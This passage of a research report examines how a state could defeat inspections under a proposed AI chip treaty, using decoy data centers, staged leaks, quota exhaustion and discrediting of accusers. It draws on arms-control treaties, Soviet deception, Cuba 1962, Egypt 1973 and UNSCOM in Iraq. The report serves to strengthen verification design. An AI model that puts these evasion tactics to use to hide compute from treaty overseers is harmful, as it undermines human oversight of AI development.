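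Governments also had less confrontational options. Some used the convention's clarification procedure, which requires a state to answer questions about its conduct within ten days. The OPCW also sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and elsewhere. Syria had joined the convention in 2013, and after its government fell in December 2024, the new authorities cooperated with inspectors. OPCW (2026) describes a January visit to undeclared items at a Syrian military base. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions by May. Challenge inspections were meant to find hidden weapons like these, but inspectors reached them only after the change of government.

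Under such a treaty, a cheating state's decoys might waste no inspections because nobody would request any, but they could still protect the real site. Decoys make an empty result more likely, and the fear of an empty result already discourages requests. Two or three well-publicized decoys might be enough to make accusers give up, long before inspectors ran out of time or money. Tucker, whom Greengarden quotes, also warned that the longer the procedure went unused, the more proof an accuser would need.

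### Thirty votes under the test-ban treaty

The nuclear test ban of 1996 makes inspections harder to start. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve an inspection within 96 hours of the request. As in the chemical convention, neither of the two states involved may vote. Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998) reproduces the treaty's text. The treaty has never entered into force, so nobody has tried its inspection rules in a real dispute.

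The 30-vote threshold was a compromise. An American government commentary, published as FAS's *Article IV*, explains that some negotiators wanted a "red-light" system, in which an inspection goes ahead unless the Council stops it. Others wanted a "green-light" system, in which the Council must first approve the inspection, and some of them sought a two-thirds majority. The test ban treaty adopted the green-light system, while the chemical convention uses the red-light one.

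A decoy campaign would affect the chemical weapons convention and the test ban treaty differently. Suppose that three of an accuser's requests have led to decoys, and only a dozen other Council members still trust it. Under the chemical convention, those twelve could stop the Council from blocking its next request, even if every other member wanted to block it. Under the test ban, the request would need eighteen more votes to go ahead. Decoys could therefore exhaust inspectors under a red-light system, where requests proceed unless blocked, because almost every request leads to a visit. A green-light system, where requests need approval, saves inspectors' time but makes discrediting the accuser a much more effective tactic. MIRI's draft AI treaty is even more exposed to that tactic because it requires consensus.

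The test ban is also stricter about evidence. A request must be based on data from the treaty's international network of sensors, technical information from national technical means, or both. A defector's story or an intercepted message from a staged conversation would probably not be enough alone. This would block some easily staged false alarms, but not a physical decoy that produced the right signals. In an AI treaty, the same rule would make small clusters harder to find, because it would exclude the whistleblowers on whom that search depends.

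Once a state makes a request, the Director-General must inform the suspected state within six hours, and inspectors have up to six days to reach the country. This delay is tolerable for an underground explosion, which nobody can move, but a state hiding chips could have most of a week to empty the building.

Although the treaty has no yearly quota, it does not require any state to accept two inspections at once. An inspection can last 60 days, and the Council can extend it by another 70. A state could therefore face about six consecutive inspections a year at 60 days each, or fewer than three at 130 days. This is coincidentally close to the range of three to seven that the Americans and Soviets argued over in 1963. A state that lured inspectors to a false site could keep them away from the real one for months, unless they recognized the mistake early. The Council can end an inspection after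 the team's first report, due within 25 days, and the team can recommend stopping later. In an AI treaty, a ban on simultaneous visits would be less harmful if each visit took a day or two.

Large chemical explosions can resemble small nuclear tests, so the treaty encourages members to announce blasts of 300 metric tons or more. FAS describes this measure as voluntary, so a state that set off such a blast unannounced, hoping to attract an inspection, would not breach the measure.

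### Could a deceived accuser be punished?

A cheating state that built a convincing decoy might waste an inspection and, if the treaty punished false accusations, could also get its rival penalized for requesting the visit. How well this would work depends on the wording of the abuse clauses.

*Article IX* requires members to "refrain from unfounded inspection requests" and take care to avoid abuse. After every challenge inspection, the Council considers whether a violation occurred, whether the request was within the convention's scope, and whether the requesting state abused its right. If the Council finds abuse, it must examine whether that state should bear any of the costs. The article does not make the requesting state pay merely because inspectors found nothing.

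An honest accuser misled by a decoy should therefore be safe, because its request was mistaken but had a basis, even if the other side had staged the evidence. However, the article doesn't define abuse and has no clause protecting accusers who acted in good faith. An accuser's protection would probably weaken with each failed inspection. After four decoys, the Council could reasonably ask why the same kind of satellite image justified a fifth request. The inspected party may take part in the review, so the state that built the decoys could use it to complain of harassment.

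The test ban has harsher penalties, but they apply in fewer cases. If the Council rejects a request because it is frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it must consider whether to act against the requesting party. It can:

- charge that state for the preparations;
- suspend its right to request inspections;
- suspend its right to serve on the Council.

The Council decides how long each suspension lasts. Substantive decisions normally require two-thirds of all members, so a penalty would probably need 34 votes.

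These penalties do not apply to an inspection that the Council approved and allowed to finish, even if the inspectors found nothing. The Council still reviews such a case for abuse and can refer it to the conference of all members under the treaty's general compliance rules. But at least 30 governments would have supported the request, and they would be reluctant to call it abusive afterward.

The greater danger is that an accuser could lose its right to request inspections before anyone has visited the site, if enough members call its request frivolous. A request can fail because only 29 members support it, and the treaty does not specify how to determine whether the others thought it frivolous or merely weak. Losing that right would help a cheating state more than using up a quota, since the accuser could no longer request any inspections. But the cheating state would have to persuade 34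 governments that the request was frivolous, which a decoy alone is unlikely to do. The tactic would probably fail against a major power with many allies.

Both treaties also encourage states to ask for an explanation before requesting an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that the chemical convention makes this step compulsory, Greengarden writes, while the European Union says it is optional. Asking first takes time, but it can protect an accuser. If the suspected state refused to explain a building that later turned out to be empty, it would have trouble claiming that the inspection request was unreasonable.

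### Quotas in START, the CFE Treaty and the Vienna Document

Arms control agreements between the United States and Russia, and among European states, set numerical limits on inspections. START I and New START limited long-range nuclear weapons, and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. The Vienna Document sets rules on military openness for the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

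| Agreement | Main yearly limits | Who can use the visits |
|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 15 inspections to check declared data, 10 to check warhead numbers | the other side |
| New START (2010) | 18 | the other side |
| CFE Treaty (1990) | visits equal to 15% of the host's declared units and sites; challenge inspections equal to 23% of that figure | other treaty members |
| Vienna Document (2011) | 3 inspections of chosen areas, at most 1 by any one state | any of the other 56 states |

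Decoys would have been of little use against New START, because inspectors visited only declared bases. A dummy missile base elsewhere could have drawn satellite surveillance, but not an inspection. The visits were also routine and required no accusation of wrongdoing. The two sides carried out more than 300 before the pandemic interrupted inspections in 2020. The contrast with the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that a quota can make inspections ordinary enough for governments to use, as well as limit their number.

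The CFE Treaty's limit on inspections grew with the size of the host's forces. In the treaty's long-term phase, a country with 200 declared units and sites had to accept up to 30 visits to them a year and about seven challenge inspections. A similar link would suit AI, since a country with 500 large data centers has more places to hide chips than a country with five. But the CFE formula counted only what a state declared, so undeclared decoys would have given inspectors more to check without allowing them more visits. The treaty also let a state refuse a challenge inspection if it gave reasonable assurances that the area contained no weapons limited by the treaty.

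The Vienna Document's quota is the easiest to exhaust. Each country has to accept only three inspections a year from all other states combined, and the count resets each January. Inspections have reportedly run out early in the year, and friendly governments have reportedly used some of them. The rules make both outcomes likely. Even an honest government has a reason to inspect in January, because others may use the remaining visits if it waits. The limit of one visit per state prevents a single accuser from using all three, but three helpful allies can still use them up and close a country to further inspections until the next year.

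It would be hard to prove that an ally had used up the quota deliberately, since a friendly visit looks the same as any other. Early exhaustion is therefore weak evidence of a plot, but it shows that a state might not need decoys to use up a shared quota. Three allied inspection teams cost far less than even one dummy data center, and their visits don't risk exposing a deception. This was impossible under New START, because only the other side could use the visits.

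The Vienna Document allows a state to invite extra visitors to dispel concerns about its military activities. Ukraine did so in March 2014, during Russia's seizure of Crimea, and about thirty states sent personnel. Because these visits depend on the host's invitation, other states cannot use them to inspect a country that wants to hide a violation.

### Do bans on concealment cover decoys?

Many arms control treaties protect satellites and other national technical means from interference. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, members "shall not interfere" with them, according to the text published by the treaty's organization, the CTBTO. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reads this as a ban on destroying, blinding, jamming or otherwise interfering with them. A decoy does not destroy, blind or jam a satellite. The satellite takes an accurate picture of a real building,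 and an analyst misinterprets it. Treating decoys as "otherwise interfering" would stretch the phrase, since the examples before it all involve attacks on the equipment, though a lawyer could argue for that reading.

Some arms control treaties ban concealment, which comes close to banning decoys. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 prohibited "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by national technical means, and START I, New START and the CFE Treaty had similar rules. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has no general equivalent, but it requires members to cooperate with each other to facilitate verification. That duty may be the best legal argument against a decoy under the treaty, because building a false target is hard to describe as cooperation.

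The United States once planned to use decoys while such rules were in force. In 1979 the Carter administration proposed moving 200 MX nuclear missiles among 4,600 shelters, with dummies in the empty ones, so that Soviet planners would not know which shelters to attack. Crews would have opened the shelters from time to time so that Soviet satellites could check the total. The Soviet Union objected to the plan, and the Reagan administration abandoned it in 1981. The United States argued that a state could hide the location of its missiles but not their number. A state could not use that argument to hide chips under an AI treaty that required it to register every chip's location, but the register would not cover a dummy building, which contains no chips.

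Intent would also be hard to prove. Armies build decoys to protect real targets from bombing, and the test ban allows states to protect sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty. A government caught with a fake data center could say it was meant to divert enemy missiles.

Even a clear ban on concealment would leave a gap, because an accuser would have to show what a decoy conceals. If the country has no hidden chips, the decoy conceals nothing and probably breaks no rule, however many inspections it wastes. If the country does have hidden chips, the decoy is part of the concealment, but the accuser can prove this only by finding them. That would be evidence of a much more serious violation, so the accuser would hardly need the charge about the decoy.

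## Strategic deception in practice: Soviet maskirovka, Cuba in 1962 and Egypt in 1973

Armies have much more experience with decoys than treaty inspectors do. Soviet forces used dummy equipment and staged activity throughout the Second World War, and their records show how many decoys they built, what made them convincing and how the Germans reacted. The United States, watching Cuba in 1962, and Israel, watching Egypt in 1973, failed to act on true warnings after a series of false ones. Neither had treaty inspectors at the sites, so both had to judge the warnings from outside.

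### Dummy tanks and the soldiers who moved them

Maskirovka is the Soviet and Russian military term for hiding one's own forces and misleading the enemy about them. *Soviet Deception Operations during World War II* (Pirnie, 1985) lists four methods named in the Red Army's 1939 regulations: concealment, simulation, misinformation, and demonstrations or feints. A net over a real tank is concealment, while a wooden tank in an empty field is simulation. Misinformation is a false message, such as a report that a captured officer sends by radio. A demonstration or feint is real military activity in a place that does not matter. By these definitions, a dummy data center would be simulation, and trucks driving to and from it would be a demonstration.

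Imitation can be very simple. At an air show in July 1955, the Soviet Union flew the same ten bombers past the reviewing stand six times, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012). Americans overestimated Soviet bomber production and pushed harder to build more bombers of their own.

In the summer of 1942, Soviet commanders west of Moscow wanted the Germans to expect an attack in the wrong sector. *Camouflage* (Matsulenko, Beketov and colleagues, 1989), a translation of two Soviet military studies from the 1970s, reports that the operation used 833 mock-ups of tanks, guns, trucks and field kitchens, along with seven companies of soldiers, 122 vehicles, nine real tanks and eleven radios. At night the soldiers set up columns of mock-ups on the roads. Once German aircraft had spotted a column, the soldiers moved it elsewhere. They also towed dummy tanks across fields to leave tracks, and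 during air raids they threw bottles of burning liquid to simulate damage. German bombers attacked a railway station near one of the false columns, and German commanders reinforced part of the sector.

The Soviet officers concluded afterward that they had used too few real troops. To be convincing, each false assembly area needed a rifle company, three tanks and six antiaircraft weapons. A dummy data center would have the same problem, because inspectors would soon suspect that an empty hall with no deliveries, staff or power use was a decoy.

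Soviet authors had reasons to praise Soviet deception, but German records provide a check on one later operation. Before attacking near Lvov in July 1944, the Soviets simulated large tank forces on their southern flank while moving the real ones north. *Soviet Operational Deception* (Armstrong, 1989) reports that one of the armies set out 453 dummy tanks and 568 dummy guns. The Soviets counted 68 German reconnaissance flights over the false assembly areas and estimated that German artillery fired 2,900 shells at bogus targets. But German situation maps show that intelligence officers did not believe in the false tank forces, though they still failed to notice that some whole armies had moved north.

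Decoys can therefore help even if they convince nobody, as long as checking them takes up aircraft and analysts' time. How much they helped at Lvov is unclear, because the real units moved mostly at night and in radio silence, and by 1944 the Germans had too few reconnaissance aircraft to cover the front anyway.

*Maskirovka* (Beaumont, 1982) describes another Soviet operation, which used only messages and one prisoner, a captured German lieutenant colonel. From August 1944 to April 1945, the Soviets used him to persuade Berlin that 2,500 German soldiers were trapped behind Soviet lines and fighting their way home. The Germans dropped supplies, agents and radio operators to this imaginary force and tried to verify that it existed, but never became quite certain. The Soviets apparently also used the exchange to learn how German commanders and intelligence officers made decisions. A party cheating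 on an AI treaty could learn something similar by watching which decoys led to inspection requests and which ones analysts ignored.

### More doubt, or one wrong answer

*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study for the CIA, distinguishes two kinds of deception. Ambiguity-increasing deception keeps several possibilities plausible, so that the victim delays a decision or spreads resources thinly. Misleading deception reduces doubt by making one wrong answer look attractive.

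Before invading Sicily in 1943, the British threatened several other places around the Mediterranean and pretended to postpone the false invasions twice. German testimony suggests that this confused the Germans about where and when to expect an attack. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, by contrast, the Allies encouraged the Germans to expect a larger invasion at a single false location, near Calais. Strong German forces stayed there for six weeks after the landings, waiting for it.

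Misleading deception can achieve more, but few commanders stake everything on one prediction. Daniel and colleagues note that an attempt to mislead often only adds doubt. The distinction is still in use. A U.S. Army manual quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2019) lists delay, paralysis and scattered forces among the effects of ambiguity-increasing deception.

Forty decoys spread around a country would add ambiguity, while one elaborate dummy with a staged leak about it would mislead. A single inspection exposes the elaborate dummy and ends the deception, but it rules out only one of the forty decoys. Ambiguity is therefore the more promising aim against inspectors, even though misleading deception tends to be more effective in war.

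Daniel and colleagues also count a deception as successful only if it changes the victim's beliefs, those beliefs change the victim's actions, and the deceiver benefits from those actions. A decoy that draws an inspection meets the first two conditions. It meets the third only if the real site escapes a visit it would otherwise have received, or if the accuser's embarrassment protects the site later.

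By this standard, Daniel and Herbig still found that deception almost always helps those who attempt it. Their evidence comes largely from the Second World War, when a German general who doubted that there was an army opposite Calais could not demand to inspect its camps.

### How the Soviet Union shipped missiles to Cuba

In the spring of 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided to station nuclear missiles in Cuba. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002), a study in the CIA's journal, reconstructs how Soviet officers hid the operation. At first only five officers did the central planning. They wrote the plan by hand and, for months, sent nothing about it by radio or cable, even in code. They named the operation Anadyr, after a river in the Soviet far north, and told the troops that they were going to a cold region. Many units packed skis, felt boots and fleece-lined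 parkas.

The ships left from eight ports, with tractors and trucks on deck and weapons below. Captains learned their destination from sealed envelopes opened in the Atlantic, and many ships falsely declared that they were sailing to Guinea. Soldiers stayed below deck, where temperatures reached 120 degrees Fahrenheit. Specialists flew in posing as machine operators and irrigation experts, though they knew almost nothing about those jobs. The first medium-range missiles reached the Cuban port of Mariel on September 8, and the first nuclear warheads followed on October 4. Throughout September, Soviet diplomats assured the Kennedy administration that the weapons were purely defensive.

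American intelligence knew a Soviet build-up was under way but misjudged its size and purpose. In the State Department's *Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence, February 6* (1963), the CIA's director said his agencies had detected the influx from mid-July, when only about 500 Soviet military technicians were on the island. The Soviet plan called for 50,874 personnel, and about 41,900 were in Cuba by late October. American agencies had estimated only a quarter as many, according to Hansen.

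Anadyr mostly used concealment to support a single false story, that Moscow was sending Cuba only farm machinery and defensive weapons. This needed few dummies or staged alarms, and most of the noise in the intelligence came from sources outside the operation.

### True reports among false ones

Refugees and exiles reported medium-range missiles in Cuba well before the first one arrived on September 8, 1962. At Opa-locka in Florida, CIA officers screened many reports from people who had left the island. Some described Mongolian or Chinese troops, and earlier ones had placed Soviet weapons in caves and underground hangars. The first true reports of missiles came from the same kinds of people and sounded much like the false ones, so analysts found them easy to dismiss. The informants did have a poor record, but it was little help in judging new reports once missiles had begun to arrive.

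Moscow and Havana may have exploited this distrust. Hansen writes that they leaked accurate information about the deployment through exile organizations that the CIA did not consider credible. Cuban intelligence had also intercepted about 17,000 letters that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles, and in late September it let them continue to Miami. The CIA reportedly ignored them.

The evidence for this part of the story is thin because it rests on one former Cuban intelligence officer, whose article Hansen describes as the only published account of its kind at the time. Clark (2021) retells the story but relies on Hansen. An intelligence service might also prefer to remember leaks it had failed to stop as deliberate.

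If the account is true, a state cheating on a treaty could use this tactic without building anything. It would spread false stories about hidden chips through certain exiles or websites, wait for analysts to stop trusting them, and then release the true story through the same sources. Real whistleblowers would then sound like they were telling more false stories. But the tactic reveals the location of the real site, so it fails as soon as one analyst checks.

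American assumptions may also explain the surprise. On September 19, the CIA's Board of National Estimates judged that the Soviets were unlikely to put strategic offensive weapons in Cuba, a conclusion that *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) attributes partly to mental traps. The CIA's director, John McCone, was more suspicious. The *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31* (1962) records that on August 10 he told senior officials the shipments might include medium-range ballistic missiles. No such missile had yet arrived, so he must have been reasoning from Soviet motives and general signs of a build-up rather than from an accurate sighting.

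A third explanation is a gap in aerial photography. *Photo Gap Delayed Discovery*, another article in the CIA's journal, notes that a U-2 spy plane flew over Cuba on August 5, a few days too early to show the build-up. In September, officials restricted U-2 flights because they feared that new Soviet antiaircraft missiles would shoot one down. For more than five weeks, no U-2 photographed the part of western Cuba where crews were preparing the first missile sites.

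A U-2 finally crossed the area on October 14 and took 928 photographs in six minutes. The sites were easy to recognize from above because the launchers, fuel trucks and buildings stood in open country with no camouflage against aircraft. A few detailed reports from informants, describing very long trailers and a guarded area near San Cristóbal, had helped analysts decide where to send the plane.

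The missiles had been in Cuba for 36 days by then. Discounted refugee reports and a lack of reconnaissance flights both contributed to the delay, but the lack of flights probably mattered more. Once a plane flew over, its photographs settled the question regardless of what anyone thought of the refugees' reports. In 36 days, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could complete three banned training runs, and aerial photographs would not show whether a plain warehouse contained such a cluster.

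### Checking that the missiles had left

The weeks after the crisis resemble a treaty inspection more closely than the weeks before it. Khrushchev agreed on October 28 to withdraw the missiles, but Fidel Castro refused to admit United Nations inspectors. The United States therefore had to check from outside Cuba that no missiles remained, while informants on the island sent many reports of missiles hidden from aerial reconnaissance.

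The CIA's *The Aftermath*, a collection of declassified records, includes a November 29 memorandum that assesses these reports. Most of the informants had no track record, and some of their stories were plainly wrong. Photographs and other checks did not clearly confirm any of the reports, but the agency could not disprove them all. One Soviet installation, near Mayarí Arriba in eastern Cuba, still looked as if it might be connected to missiles. There is no sign that Moscow or Havana arranged these alarms, but the alarms left the kind of doubt that a decoy campaign would try to create.

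The CIA estimated how many missiles could have arrived instead of trying to resolve every report. Only seven Soviet ships in the Cuban trade had hatches large enough for a 68-foot missile package. Those ships had made thirteen voyages, six of which had almost certainly carried missiles. At six missiles per voyage, that made 36. The Soviets said they had delivered and withdrawn 42, which was consistent with the estimate. One or more of the other seven voyages might have brought more missiles, but the ships' arrival times and evidence of other cargo suggested that the total was not much higher than 36. The agency concluded that few missiles, if any, remained.

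The agency also asked why Moscow would keep a handful of missiles that would add little military strength and whose discovery would cause a second crisis that Castro's government would probably not survive. In January 1963, the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, January 9* still conceded that aerial photographs could not prove that the caves held no strategic missiles. By then, American planes were covering the whole island every week, and officials expected the flights to reveal any attempt to put missiles back into service.

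Counting ships made the false reports less credible because it limited how many missiles could be in Cuba. Sales and shipping records for AI chips could set a similar limit under a treaty. If a country can have only 2,000 unreported chips, a hundred suspicious buildings cannot all be large hidden clusters. The limit would be much looser than in Cuba, though, because even Scher and colleagues' low estimate of 100,000 smuggled H100s in China would make many false reports plausible. Counting chips also cannot show which building holds them, and decoys would still make them harder to find.

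### Egypt's exercises and Israel's false alarm

On October 6, 1973, Egypt attacked across the Suez Canal and surprised the Israeli army, which had been watching the Egyptian preparations for days. Hansen notes that Moscow had trained Egyptian forces in deception before the crossing. Unlike the Soviets in Cuba, Egypt did much of its preparation in full view, so that Israel would get used to seeing it.

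Israel kept only a small force on the canal and relied on reservists, who needed two or three days to reach the front in strength. Calling them up took workers out of offices and factories. Egypt could therefore make Israel choose between an expensive mobilization and the risk of being caught unprepared just by appearing ready to attack. It repeatedly held exercises near the canal, and called up and released its own reservists.

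In the spring of 1973, Israel received warnings of an attack in mid-May. One source was Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to Egypt's president who was passing secrets to Israeli intelligence. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought war was unlikely. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, took the warnings more seriously and ordered an alert that included a partial call-up and lasted into August. Estimates of its cost range from about $10 million to $35 million. No attack came, so Zeira appeared to have been right and Elazar too cautious. The alert therefore strengthened Zeira, the official most inclined to dismiss the next warning.

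In the autumn, Egypt described a new build-up at the canal as an exercise. On October 4 it announced that it was releasing some reservists. Israel raised the alert level of its regular forces the next day, but ordered a large-scale mobilization only on the morning of October 6, after Marwan warned that war was about to begin. The attack started at about two o'clock that afternoon.

People still disagree about how much the May alert contributed to this failure. Egyptian president Anwar Sadat wrote in his memoirs that he had staged the May crisis as a deception. He also quoted Israeli defense minister Moshe Dayan as saying that Sadat had twice made him mobilize at a cost of $10 million, so he had not taken the third occasion seriously. Sadat had an obvious interest in telling the story this way. Egyptian planners had also considered May as a date for the real attack, so the spring warnings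 may have been accurate reports of a war that Egypt then postponed.

The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, gave more weight to the assumption, known in Israel as "the Concept," that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Zeira believed this before the May alert, so the false alarm cannot explain his original mistake. The alert probably made the belief harder to challenge, because events had seemed to confirm it. Richards Heuer, a psychologist of intelligence analysis who contributed to the study by Daniel and colleagues, argued that people tend to keep their first hypothesis even after a warning of possible deception.

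Elazar's behavior is better evidence for the effect of false alarms. In May he acted against the advice of Zeira, his intelligence chief, but in the first days of October he did not mobilize the reserves. But Egypt had given him a believable explanation for the build-up, and Zeira was still telling him that war was unlikely. These influences can be separated in laboratory studies of repeated false alarms, but not in a single war.

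Egypt deliberately used military exercises to make its war preparations hard to recognize. In October 1973, the deception did not fully end until the attack, when exposure no longer mattered. A state hiding chips for a single twelve-day training run would be in a similar position, but one hiding them for years would be more like the Soviet Union in Cuba, where any reconnaissance flight could have exposed the missiles.

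The comparison with treaty inspections is weakest on the burden of responding to an alarm. Mobilizing disrupted Israel's whole economy, which gave its leaders a strong reason to wait for better evidence. Checking a suspicious data center might take ten inspectors a day or two. After a false alarm, a government would have much less reason to hold back from the next inspection, unless it was running out of visits or feared for its credibility.

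## Iraq and the UN inspectors, 1991–1998

Unlike the Americans watching Cuba or the Israelis watching Egypt, the United Nations inspectors in Iraq from 1991 had the right to enter any building without warning, with no limit on the number of inspections. Even so, the inspections had stopped by the end of 1998. Iraq wore the inspectors down mainly by delaying and refusing access, while the members of the Security Council found it increasingly hard to agree on a response.

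### Unlimited inspections

The UN Security Council set up the inspection system after a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. *Resolution 687 (1991)*, which set the ceasefire terms, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. Iraq had 15 days to declare everything it held. A new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), would then check the declaration and supervise the destruction of the weapons, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would deal with nuclear weapons. A ban on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, would stay in force until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied.

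Iraq accepted the inspectors' detailed rights in an exchange of letters in May 1991. According to the United Nations' overview of UNSCOM, inspectors could travel without notice, enter any site above or below ground, copy documents, interview officials, take samples and inspect any number of sites at once. UNSCOM chose the sites itself, without a Security Council vote on each visit, whereas MIRI's draft AI treaty would require its Executive Council to vote on each one.

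In December 1993, UNSCOM had 35 staff in New York, 23 in Bahrain and 77 in Baghdad, according to a United Nations progress report. It later employed more than 200 people, plus about 700 visiting experts a year, according to its January 1999 report, which two ambassadors, Türk and van Walsum (1999), circulated in *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands*. Its annual budget was about $35 million according to the same report, or $25–30 million according to the UN overview. Governments also lent aircraft, equipment and experts worth about twice the cash budget.

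By the end of 1998 UNSCOM had sent more than 250 missions to Iraq, many of which visited several sites. Between April and October 1997, visiting teams made more than 170 site inspections and resident teams more than 700, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war. In those six months, the teams made over forty times as many inspections as MIRI's draft would allow in one country in a year. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because most monitoring visits went to sites that Iraq had declared.

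### Delays, new declarations and missing documents

Iraq began obstructing inspectors within weeks of their arrival. A United Nations chronology records that in June 1991 Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from trucks carrying calutrons, machines for enriching uranium. In July 1992 Iraq kept a team out of the Ministry of Agriculture for about three weeks. UNSCOM expected to find weapons archives there, but when inspectors got in, the evidence suggested that someone had removed material in the meantime. In March 1996 teams waited up to 17 hours to enter five sites. A delay of either length could give a state enough time to truck AI chips away.

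Iraq also tried to predict the visits. UNSCOM concluded that Iraqi officials had tracked its teams closely enough to work out when and where some inspections would happen, which made the inspectors' right to arrive without notice of little use in those cases.

Iraq's declarations took up even more of the inspectors' time. In *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation To The UN Security Council* (1998), the Australian diplomat who chaired UNSCOM compared what Iraq had declared in 1991 with what it had kept back.

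| | Declared in 1991 | Kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Missile warheads for chemical or biological agents | 30 | 45 |
| Chemical munitions, filled and empty | 38,000 | 46,000 |
| Biological weapons | none | all |

Iraq secretly destroyed much of the hidden material in the summer of 1991 and admitted this only in March 1992. It said it had kept no records of the destruction. It kept revising its account for six more years, usually after inspectors found evidence against the previous version. Its chemical weapons declaration grew from 88 pages in 1992 to 440 in 1996, and its biological weapons declaration grew from a few pages to 622.

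Each new version of Iraq's account required inspectors to do more interviews, more digging and more study of old photographs. For example, Iraq claimed that it had blown up some missile launchers in July 1991. Inspectors marked the spots with crosses, compared them with aerial photographs from that month and saw no sign of destruction. In August 1997 Iraq changed the date to October 1991. Butler told the Council that Iraqi officials had coached witnesses for years to support the wrong date.

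The largest revision came in August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons and led inspectors to about 150 crates of documents on a chicken farm. Aerial photographs showed that several shipping containers had left the farm shortly before. UNSCOM had to withdraw earlier favorable conclusions, which it had based largely on Iraq's own declarations.

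Other documents disappeared while inspectors waited outside. In September 1997 a team filmed people at one site burning papers and dumping ash into a river. In July 1998 the chief inspector of another team found a record at Iraqi Air Force headquarters indicating that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had claimed. Iraqi officials took the document back.

### Special rules for sensitive sites

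After Kamel's defection, UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq had hidden the documents. The investigation led UNSCOM to the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, which also protected President Saddam Hussein. In June 1996 Iraq refused access to four of six sites that UNSCOM linked to concealment. The Security Council unanimously demanded entry on June 12, and Iraq turned inspectors away again the next day, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996).

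UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, flew to Baghdad and reached a compromise with Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz on June 22. Iraq promised immediate access to every site. In return, UNSCOM would use special procedures at a few sites that Iraq considered sensitive for national security. Ekéus later told the Iraq Inquiry that these rules guaranteed inspections but implied some delay. According to a declassified US Department of Defense note, *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities*, he agreed because he believed he had no other way to make Iraq comply. Iraq then used the rules to slow and limit inspections of security buildings and ministries.

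The compromise failed its first test within a month, when Iraq stopped a team on a road that supposedly ran through "presidential areas." In September 1997 an Iraqi officer manhandled an inspector who was photographing vehicles moving inside a sensitive site. Before June 1996 Iraq had no right to delay an inspection anywhere. The new rules allowed some delay at sites Iraq called sensitive, which gave it a reason to use that label. An AI treaty with special rules for classified government data centers would create the same incentive.

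By the end of 1997 Iraq had declared eight presidential compounds completely off limits. Butler told the news agency IPS that they contained more than 1,000 buildings. In January 1998 Aziz also asked for a three-month halt to inspections of these and other sensitive places, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.N. Program to Disarm Iraq in Peril, Chief Says*.

UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated an agreement, signed on February 23, that opened all eight compounds to inspectors but required senior diplomats to accompany them (Annan, 1998, *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President*). The detailed procedures required at least two diplomats and advance notice of each visit (Annan, 1998, *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President*). UNSCOM or the IAEA would decide when to send the notice, so a visit could still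 come as a surprise. The text does not support the Council on Foreign Relations' description of the deal as exempting the compounds from inspection.

The agreement worked at first. Inspectors surveyed the eight compounds and even entered the Ministry of Defense. But by the end of the survey, the two sides disagreed about whether inspectors could keep coming back.

### Refusal, threat and late concession

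In most of these disputes, Iraq refused something, the Council or its strongest members threatened a penalty, and Iraq then complied late and often only in part.

| Date | What Iraq did | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1991 | Kept inspectors in a parking lot for four days over nuclear documents | Council threatened enforcement | Inspectors left with the documents |
| July 1992 | Refused entry to the Ministry of Agriculture | Council declared a breach of the ceasefire resolution | Entry after about three weeks |
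| January 1993 | Barred UNSCOM's aircraft | France, Britain and the United States bombed sites in southern Iraq | Flights resumed |
| October 1994 | Threatened to stop cooperating and moved troops toward Kuwait | United States sent troops | Iraq withdrew its forces and resumed cooperation |
| June 1996 | Refused entry to security sites | Council condemned Iraq | Special rules for sensitive sites |
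| October–November 1997 | Expelled American inspectors | Council restricted travel by Iraqi officials; Russia mediated | Inspectors returned |
| January–February 1998 | Kept presidential compounds closed | More than 25,000 American troops gathered in the Gulf | Special rules for presidential sites |
| August–November 1998 | Stopped disarmament work, then all cooperation | United States prepared air strikes | Iraq promised full cooperation |
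| December 1998 | Blocked inspectors again | United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days | Inspections ended |

At best, each Iraqi concession restored access that Iraq was already required to give. Iraq also gained new rules in its favor in the rounds of 1996 and early 1998.

UNSCOM lost time in every round. The United Nations' *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998) records virtually no progress in verifying disarmament during the four-month crisis that began in October 1997. While Iraq was blocking inspections in November, it moved monitored equipment out of view of UNSCOM's cameras. Inspectors then had to carry out several extra inspections to check whether Iraq had misused the equipment, and they found no direct evidence that it had.

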